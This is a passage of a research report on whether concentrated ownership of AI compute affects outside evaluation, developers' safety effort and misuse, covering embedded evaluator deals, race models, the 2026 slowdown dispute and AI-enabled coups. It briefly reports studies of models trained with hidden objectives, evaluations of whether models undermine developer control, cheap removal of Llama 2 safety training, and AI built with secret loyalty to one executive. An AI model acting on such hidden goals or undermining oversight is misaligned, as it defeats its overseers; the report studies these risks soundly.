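These cases strongly suggest that lack of access limits outside scrutiny of the leading closed models. But they are not a fair sample, because evaluators write about what their access revealed, and nobody records the flaws that a team would have found with more chips. Nearly all the examples also involve Anthropic, which may be more open than other developers.

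### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its findings. Anthropic can still require the team to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

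OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project to find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control.

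Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Under one term he quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. That could delay or block a finding even if OpenAI never asks for a redaction.

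| Work | Size | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of Anthropic | Lightweight | Internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | Internal data, private risk report, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
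| METR's team at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | No veto, some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Redactions, and confirmation of what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, raw reasoning and internal tests | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

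The study of research speed shows why publication should be measured separately from depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives staffing figures for the study that come to about 28 person-weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The study was among the deepest outside examinations of any developer, but much weaker on publication than an ordinary academic paper. METR could at least tell readers what kind of evidence was missing.

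In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this kind of secrecy is a serious problem because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant can certify a company's books against known standards without making the receipts public. Because AI evaluators lack such standards, other experts need to see their evidence to judge their conclusions and develop better methods.

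We cannot tell from the agreements whether compute or access does more to help evaluators find flaws, because evaluators usually get both from the same company. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the speed study, mostly for analysing data. OpenAI is covering the cost of compute for Transluce and supplying it for Apollo Research's first stage.

Free compute also makes evaluators more dependent on the company they evaluate. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the developer. METR and Transluce took no payment for these projects, which helps, but an evaluator that runs all its tests on a developer's account could lose that account.

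Other resources may be scarce too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or developers ignore their findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That would pay for a lot of staff and computing, but Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

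### How concentration could affect access

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may examine their models, although other companies own nearly all the chips those models run on. The developers would still make that decision if a hundred companies owned the chips. If access is the main limit on scrutiny, concentrated chip ownership can help or harm scrutiny mainly by changing how many frontier developers there are and how they behave.

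Scrutiny could be easier when there are few developers. For its report in early 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. With forty frontier developers and the same staff, it could have spent only a tenth as much time on each. Competition also gives developers a reason for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and a company with fewer rivals would have less reason to withhold such information.

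An evaluator who can get access from only four developers has reason to avoid offending any of them. If there were more developers, some might compete for customers by inviting outside evaluations, or release their weights, as Meta did with Llama, so that evaluators wouldn't need permission. Whether concentration helps or hurts access overall is an open question. A researcher could start by recording what happens to outside evaluations when a developer merges with another or stops building frontier models.

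### An experiment with compute and access

The best way to separate the effects of computing power and access is to vary both in the same experiment. Suppose a group of frontier developers agreed to let outside teams examine their models for three months. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get 5,000 GPU hours and the other half 50,000. Half of each group, again chosen at random, would get ordinary access, and the rest would get raw reasoning, model checkpoints, internal records and a version of the model without safeguards. All the teams would have the same number of staff.

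The outcome would be the number of serious flaws each team found. The organisers would have to define a serious flaw in advance, for example as one that would justify delaying a release or changing a safeguard. Judges who did not know each team's resources would check the reports and remove duplicates. A funder with no stake in the developers should pay for the computing, and the developers should not be able to veto the count.

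The table shows five possible results, with invented averages for the number of flaws per team.

| Neither | More compute only | Deeper access only | Both | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Access is the limit |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Compute is the limit |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Each helps separately |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Teams need both |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Something else is the limit, or there is little to find |

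If evaluators were limited by their access to closed models, public compute programmes would do little to improve scrutiny of those models, and rules guaranteeing access would do more. If evaluators were limited by a shortage of compute, that would support the claim about concentration only if concentrated ownership caused the shortage. If more compute and more access each helped on their own, the better investment would be whichever let evaluators find more flaws for the same money.

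The fourth result would be the easiest to miss. A lottery that gave extra computing to teams with ordinary access would show no effect, and so would a trial that gave deeper access to teams with small budgets. Both studies could be sound, but a reader who combined them would wrongly conclude that neither resource mattered.

The last result would be ambiguous unless the organisers knew how many flaws there were to find. They could solve this by planting some. [Marks, Treutlein and colleagues](2025) did so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, where they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it.

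The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. That fits the idea that access is the limiting factor, but if one team was going to fail for unrelated reasons, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the query-only team.

A proper experiment would need more teams. If the number of flaws per team varied as random counts usually do, about 16 teams would give an 80% chance of detecting the first result. Showing that teams need both resources is harder, because the researcher has to estimate whether compute helps more with deep access than without it:

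(both − access only) − (compute only − neither) = (3 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 2

With *n* teams in each of the four groups, the standard error of that estimate is √((1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / *n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, the study therefore needs 12 teams per group, or 48 in total. It probably needs more, because real teams differ in skill.

If there are fewer than 48 qualified teams, each team could examine several models in turn, with different resources each time, assigned in random order. The models would have to come from different developers, because a team that had read one company's internal records would still remember them after its access ended.

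Evaluators' own reports should provide evidence sooner and at lower cost. Transluce has promised to report what access it asks OpenAI for, what OpenAI approves or declines, and how that affects its conclusions. If other evaluators did the same and also listed the tests they dropped for lack of computing power, researchers could count how often lack of access and lack of computing power each stopped an examination.

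## Testing whether concentration changes developers' own safety work

How hard a developer looks for dangerous flaws before release largely determines whether those flaws reach the public. Concentration could increase or reduce that effort. There are theoretical reasons to expect either, studies of other industries have found both, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI. The question also became a legal dispute in September 2026, when leading developers proposed slowing down together.

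### Adding teams to a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

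Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

*s* = *μ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1

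As more teams join, each has less to lose from recklessness because it is less likely to be the winner whose AI goes wrong, so safety falls.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. The values in the table come from their formulas with *e* = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster when skill matters little (*μ* = 1), 2 teams → 5 teams | Risk of disaster when skill matters a lot (*μ* = 5), 2 teams → 5 teams |
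|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% → 60% | 0% → 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% → 72% | 3.0% → 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% → 67% | 10% → 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.5, a leader with four rivals and a lead of 0.4 runs a 20% risk of disaster, while a leader with one rival and a lead of 0.1 runs an 80% risk. Adding teams increases the danger here because it makes a close second more likely, so a researcher who can measure the lead learns little more from counting teams.

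These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and no customers, and nobody knows *μ* or *e* for AI. It is also unclear which version fits best, since developers can easily compare one another's released AI models but know much less about unreleased ones.

### Customers, money and lobbying

The race model leaves out customers and regulators, who are central to the argument of Vipra and Korinek (2023) in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, the first version of their 2024 paper. Vipra and Korinek accept that competition can lead developers to skimp on safety research, and they would prefer a monopoly held by a responsible developer to "breakneck competition". A few developers are also easier to monitor than many. Monopolists tend to sell less at a higher price, which might be an advantage if each use of AI puts other people at some risk.

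Vipra and Korinek give three reasons to expect the opposite. A company whose customers cannot easily leave has less reason to invest in quality, including privacy safeguards. A few companies earning monopoly profits can afford to develop more powerful models sooner than many companies with thin margins, and may be able to press suppliers for chips. Companies with more money at stake also lobby harder, which could weaken the regulators who are supposed to make up for the lack of competition.

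The paper recommends keeping the market open to new companies while regulating safety much as governments regulate public utilities. That is sensible if both sets of risks are real, but the paper does not estimate the size of either. The argument for monopoly also depends heavily on the monopolist being responsible, and competition does not reliably select the most careful developer.

### What the price of compute does

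Neither of these arguments requires anyone to own a large share of the world's chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, bring in compute directly, through its price. In their model, competing developers buy compute and divide it between performance (*X*ₚ) and safety (*X*ₛ):

performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

safety *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, *A* and *B* are constants, and *α* and *β* measure how well each kind of work scales with compute. The important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

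Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 95% chance of avoiding disaster, or odds of 19 to 1. If *θ* is 0.5, the chance rises to 95.8%. If *θ* is 1.5, it falls to 94.1%. For identical developers, a higher price of compute therefore improves safety only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. So if concentrated ownership makes compute expensive, AI could become safer or more dangerous, depending on the values of *α*, *β* and *θ*, which nobody has measured well.

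Cloud companies can also charge some developers less than others. In the model, a modest discount for one developer can reduce safety, because it buys more performance and keeps the race going. A very large discount increases safety, because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. The risk of disaster then approaches zero.

Jensen and colleagues point out that this last result depends on developers wanting performance only in order to win. Real developers earn more from better AI systems even when they are well ahead, so a dominant developer might well keep spending on performance. Giving the discount to the more careful developer isn't always safer either, since a careless rival may cut corners to keep up. The claims come from solving the model at many chosen values, not from proofs. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave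 the race, which seriously limits its use for studying concentration.

### Garages, reactors and hospitals

Economists have measured how safety changed with competition in other industries. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, used 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors passed a considerably higher share of vehicles, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The law restricted what garages could charge, so they seem to have competed by being lenient. The link between competition and pass rates is an association, but the evidence on lost customers makes leniency a more convincing explanation.

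Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no such damage at American nuclear plants. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures.

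One likely reason is that shutdowns are expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million of revenue for each day it is closed, and a company without regulated prices cannot easily pass that loss on to customers. But ownership also became more concentrated. In a 2012 study of the same sales, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram reported that three companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity, and that reactors' operating efficiency rose by 10%. Hausman's result could therefore reflect stronger incentives to avoid shutdowns, more experienced owners or both.

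Studies of the English National Health Service have found that competition between hospitals can improve care or worsen it. In 2006 the service gave patients more choice of hospital while the government fixed the prices. *Death by Market Power* (2013), by Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, compared areas where patients had many hospitals to choose from with areas where they had few, before and after the change. It found that a 10% fall in the HHI, a measure of market concentration, reduced the death rate from heart attacks by about 3%, at no extra cost.

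In the 1990s, by contrast, English hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in *Competition and Quality* (2008) that competition in that period shortened waiting times but raised death rates from heart attacks. Buyers could observe waiting times more easily than death rates, so hospitals appear to have shortened waits in ways that let death rates rise.

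| Case | Who suffers from poor safety | What the customer wants | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Mostly other people | A pass | Less safe |
| Nuclear plants | Owners, workers and neighbours | Electricity | No worse, in some ways safer |
| Hospitals with fixed prices | The patient | Good treatment | Safer |
| Hospitals with negotiated prices | The patient, while a public body pays | Low prices and short waits | Less safe |

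For AI, this suggests that competition will affect different kinds of safety differently. A company whose coding agent deletes its files bears the damage and can switch to another developer, so competition should discourage that fault. Someone who wants help with hacking prefers weak safeguards, as the owner of a dirty car prefers a lenient garage, so competition could weaken them. If a model escapes its developer's control, most of the victims may never have been customers. A single safety score could average these effects and show no change.

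The size of these effects does not carry over to AI. New York had thousands of garages, whereas only a handful of companies develop frontier models. American reactors have government inspectors permanently on site, while AI developers have only begun to admit a few outside evaluators. Strict inspection may be why competition did no visible damage to nuclear safety. Hausman had to rely on lesser failures because nuclear disasters are too rare to compare. Researchers studying AI will have the same problem, and fewer small failures do not guarantee a lower risk of catastrophe.

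### The slowdown dispute of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described why companies might not slow down on their own. All might be better off with a slower race, but each has reason to keep going whatever the others do.

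On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also called for regulation, outside evaluators and coordination with other countries, including authoritarian ones, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

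Competitors who agree to limit what they sell risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei therefore asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The scope of the exemption matters because sharing test methods restricts competition much less than agreeing on release dates.

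The idea had some support in Congress. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By September there was strong opposition. The Trump administration accused the leading companies of "moat-digging", meaning that they want to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

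On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and argue that a joint slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking for an exemption. As of early December, no exemption appears to have become law, and no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

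The chief executives' statements are public, but the plaintiffs still have to prove that they amount to an agreement. The statements also don't show that anyone slowed down. To find out, a researcher could compare the time between each developer's models before and after 12 September. Even a clear slowdown would be hard to interpret, because the worries about losing control of AI that prompted the essay could have led each company to slow down on its own.

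In a standard model of cartels, a slowdown is much easier to sustain among a few developers than among many. Suppose *n* equal developers share the profits of a slower race. One that breaks the agreement takes all the profit for one period, after which everyone races and nobody makes a profit. Keeping the agreement pays only if each developer values a dollar of next period's profit at 1 − 1/*n* dollars or more today. That is 75 cents with four developers and 97.5 cents with forty. The same formula applies to companies that agree to raise prices, which is why antitrust authorities distrust such agreements. The model also assumes that rivals can punish a cheat later, which they may be unable to do if one period's lead in AI is decisive.

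So the same conduct can improve safety and harm competition. Suppose a three-month delay costs 50 million subscribers $5 a month each in lost value, or $750 million in total. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $750 billion disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and the safety benefit is far harder to estimate than the loss to subscribers. A study should report the two effects separately so that readers can weigh them for themselves.

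American courts may refuse to weigh safety arguments for limiting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One contributor cited the 1978 case and said that trading competition for safety is beyond the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise. Most contributors opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition.

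The charge that leading developers are trying to shut out competitors is at least partly testable. If the leaders slow down and smaller developers do not, the smaller ones should catch up. But if the leaders also secure regulations that only large companies can easily afford to follow, the gap may widen. A shrinking gap would make the charge much less plausible, though a widening one would not prove that the leaders intended it.

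### What to record for each developer

Three measures would show a good deal about a developer's own safety effort.

| Measure | Possible definition | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time before release | Days from the end of the main training run to the first sale | The developer may be waiting for chips, or already using the model internally |
| Safety share of compute | Compute used mainly to find or reduce dangerous behaviour, divided by all research compute | Developers may relabel ordinary product work as safety |
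| Safety delays | Releases that missed a planned date for a safety reason recorded at the time | Developers may publicise flattering delays and hide dropped tests |

OpenAI said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model in March 2023, about seven months later. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. These periods are not directly comparable, because the first covers all the work between training and release and the second covers only testing, so researchers should record both. They should also record which tests the developer ran, because better tools can make testing faster without making it worse.

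The share of compute devoted to safety is also easy to misread. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI. Its total compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so 20% of the end-of-2023 total would have been about 1.2% of the end-of-2025 total. Safety compute can grow even when its share falls. If the share drops from 5% to 3% while total compute quadruples, safety researchers have 2.4 times as much as before.

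Release delays are the hardest measure to interpret. A developer that never delays a release may be reckless, or may have found its problems early. The number of delays is more informative alongside the number of releases the developer considered and the reasons it wrote down before knowing how rivals would respond.

With these records, a researcher could test whether rivalry shortens the time before release. Suppose 30 of 60 models were awaiting release when a rival overtook their developer, while the other 30 faced no such pressure. If the time before release has a standard deviation of 30 days, the standard error of the difference is 30 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or 7.7 days. The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 22 days or more. In practice the smallest detectable difference would probably be larger, because models from the same developer are not independent. Collecting 60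 releases from a handful of developers would also take several years.

### Separating compute from rivalry

Even a clear finding that rivals make developers rush would not show how concentrated ownership of compute affects their safety work. A few cloud companies now supply several evenly matched developers. If fifty cloud companies all rented most of their chips to the same dominant developer instead, ownership of compute would be far less concentrated, but that developer would face much less pressure to rush.

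The race between developers can also change while the HHI for ownership stays the same. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 left that HHI unchanged, but it could change who leads the race and by how much, because the chips now serve Anthropic instead of SpaceX's own AI developer.

A researcher therefore needs at least three measures: the concentration of compute ownership, the lead of the best developer over the second, and the price each developer pays for compute. Suppose greater concentration drives out one frontier developer, and the remaining ones respond by testing each model for five more days. If concentration also makes compute more expensive, they might cut eight days of tests to save money. They would then test each model for three fewer days overall, but a researcher who looked only at the number of rivals would conclude that concentration had made AI safer.

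## Testing the link to misuse

Concentrated compute could reduce some kinds of misuse and increase others. When a few companies provide the best AI, they may find it easier to check their customers and cut off a criminal who uses it to break into a hospital's computers. But the same control could give those companies' leaders, or a government that can give them orders, more power to abuse. An official could use the AI to track dissidents, for example. A study that counted all misuse together could find no effect even if both changes were large, because they could offset each other.

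### Checking the customers

The fullest argument that control of chips can prevent misuse comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It has four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips.
2. Chips are physical objects that people can count and withhold, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model.
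3. Most developers rent their chips from a few cloud companies, which already record usage for billing and could identify large customers and report them to a regulator.
4. The cloud company can cut off a dangerous customer, who then can't get enough chips elsewhere.

The first two premises are sound, and the third mostly holds outside China. Concentration should help with the fourth, because a customer refused by one provider has fewer others to turn to.

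But these checks apply to people who train large models, which most criminals don't do. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated this much compute would cost at least $100 million. Few criminal gangs could afford that, and the threshold is also too high to catch some capable developers. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open model, took about a seventeenth of the threshold compute, and Kaplan's December post disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below the threshold.

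Misusing a finished model is far cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network. A long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. No cloud company would notice an order of that size. Sastry and colleagues accept that controlling compute works poorly against small-scale use, and they cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 with one chip and $200.

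The developer of a closed model is therefore usually the company best placed to stop a criminal from misusing it, because the developer can read suspicious requests and ban the account. The argument that concentration reduces misuse by outsiders depends mostly on there being few capable developers, not few owners of chips.

A simple calculation shows why the number of developers could matter. Suppose each developer stops a fraction *d* of would-be abusers, and an abuser who fails with one developer tries the next. With *n* developers, the chance of getting past at least one is:

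1 − *d*^*n*

If *d* is 60%, an abuser succeeds 40% of the time with one developer and 92% of the time with five. This assumes each developer judges the abuser independently. If they share the names of banned customers, the chance with five developers could fall towards 40%. If one equally capable developer does no checks, the chance is 100% however concentrated the rest of the market is. A researcher should therefore measure the weakest checks on any model that is good enough for the crime, as well as the average.

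### How long the leaders stay ahead

The checks only help while outsiders can't get the same capability somewhere else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities spread even when compute is concentrated. They write the performance of a model as:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. As a result, a given level of performance costs less each year (the *access effect*), and a given budget buys better performance (the *performance effect*). Smaller developers gradually gain each dangerous capability, but the largest spenders usually have it first and have more advanced capabilities by the time others catch up.

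The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If costs fall by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with 1/*k* of the leader's budget can match the leader's current model after ln *k* / ln *g* years. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed by image-recognition algorithms halved every nine months and that chips' performance per dollar doubled every two years. Together these make *g* about 3.6, so a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be about 3.6 years behind. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as the more recent estimate suggests, the delay is about 2.2 years.

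Criminals rarely have to wait that long, because they can download a model that someone else trained. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025, according to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026). For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was 6–7 months behind closed models.

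It's hard to say whether the gap in hacking ability is growing. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4–7 months behind, compared with 6–10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. Its tests differ from Epoch AI's, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap widened again. Even a few months can make a big difference when the frontier is moving quickly. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

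Concentrated compute has not held open models back for much longer than this. Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, but they make several of the leading open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index in January 2026, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much compute to train as GPT-5. If better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold each year, making up that difference should have taken about 16 months. Moonshot may have caught up faster by learning from other companies' models, or the compute estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative, may be wrong.

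Concentrated compute could still give outsiders dangerous capabilities sooner. In an invented example, a closed model trained with concentrated compute can design a new kind of cyberattack in January 2027, and an open model can do so in June. If the same chips were spread among fifty developers, perhaps none would have enough to train such a model until January 2028, and an open model would follow in February. Concentration would give defenders five months to prepare instead of one, but criminals would have the capability eight months earlier. A study that measured only the gap between closed and open models would miss this earlier access.

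The value of the gap also depends on what defenders do with it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find software flaws before criminals do. They expect this to work less well in biology, where even a better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed. Software defenders also need to get fixes to users quickly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

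### Misuse from the inside

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the best-known case for worrying about misuse by insiders. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse or resign. If AI can do their work, a leader needs fewer willing people. The paper describes three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly deploy AI systems that obey only him. A company executive could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others use. A small group could keep far better AI than anyone else has and use it to plan, persuade and hack.

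The historical premise is strong, since coups often fail when soldiers refuse to take part. The premise that AI will be able to replace those people is a forecast. Concentration matters most for the premise that a few people will control the systems. Compute plays a role here because someone with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model. But an executive at a cloud company would also need the model's weights, and an executive at a developer that rents its chips would need the cloud company to keep those chips running.

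Splitting the model and the chips between two companies could therefore be a safeguard, if the cloud company knew about the misuse and was willing to cut the developer off. Google has both, so it lacks this safeguard. The HHI is calculated only from market shares, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

Having more developers doesn't necessarily reduce the danger either. With *n* developers, the expected number of successful power grabs each year is:

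*n* × chance that a developer's insiders try × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose insiders at each developer have a 1% chance of attempting misuse in a given year. If there is only one developer and an attempt succeeds 20% of the time, the expected number of successful attempts is 0.002 a year. With five developers, an attempt might succeed only 2% of the time, because the other four have AI systems that could help resist it. The expected number falls to 0.001. But if an attempt succeeds 6% of the time, the number rises to 0.003. Spreading control among five developers reduces expected misuse only if it cuts the success rate by more than a factor of five.

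Measures to stop outsiders from misusing compute can also give more power to the people who control it. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that a regulator could switch off remotely, which might stop a dangerous training run but could also help an oppressive government. They warn that more central control over compute carries serious political risks. They also suggest, more speculatively, requiring several parties to approve a very large training run. That would stop one person from acting alone, but it would also give every party a veto over new technology.

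### Too few events to compare

The worst kinds of misuse are rare, so it is almost impossible to test either claim directly. If events happen at a steady rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so *n* years without an event are compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n* a year.

Nobody appears to have used a frontier model to seize a government since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That record covers only about 3.7 years, so it alone can't rule out a rate as high as 0.8 a year, though hardly anyone thinks the rate is that high. Showing that the rate was below 1% a year would take 300 years without a coup. The early years also provide little evidence about today's risk, because the models were much weaker then.

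Comparing two rates takes more events still. Suppose a researcher observes two groups of countries for the same length of time and counts *a* serious attacks in one and *b* in the other. The standard error of the logarithm of *b*/*a* is √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, ln 2 must be at least 2.8 times that standard error. If *b* is twice *a*, this requires:

*a* = 1.5 × (2.8 / ln 2)² ≈ 25

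The researcher therefore needs about 25 events in one group and 49 in the other. If attacks of the relevant severity happen once a year in the first group, the study takes 25 years.

Smaller crimes such as phishing are common enough to study, but they may be a poor guide to catastrophes. Better customer checks might stop thousands of amateurs but have no effect on a foreign intelligence agency.

For crimes of moderate severity, the delay before open models catch up with closed ones allows a more practical test. If developers' monitoring holds criminals back, attacks that need a new capability should stay rare while only closed models have it, then rise once an open model matches them. A researcher could compare the five months before the open release with the five after, using attacks that don't need the capability as a control for any general growth in crime. About 25 attacks before the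 release and 49 after would be enough to detect a doubling if the control group's rate were already well known. The increase might still be too small to detect if companies had used the first five months to fix their software, which would hide the effect of monitoring.

### The provider that looks hardest finds the most

Researchers can usually count only the misuse that someone has detected and reported. Suppose 1,000 people misuse each of two developers' models, and one developer detects 60% of them while the other detects 10%. The first reports 600 cases and the second 100, so the more careful developer appears to have six times as much misuse. Even if it had deterred half of the people misusing its models, it would still report 300 cases, three times as many as the other developer.

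Relying on reported misuse could bias a study of concentration. Large developers can afford more investigators, so reported misuse may rise as the market concentrates even if actual misuse falls. Reports also miss some misuse of open models. AISI notes that developers can't universally monitor or ban users once a model's weights are public, so someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no record with any provider.

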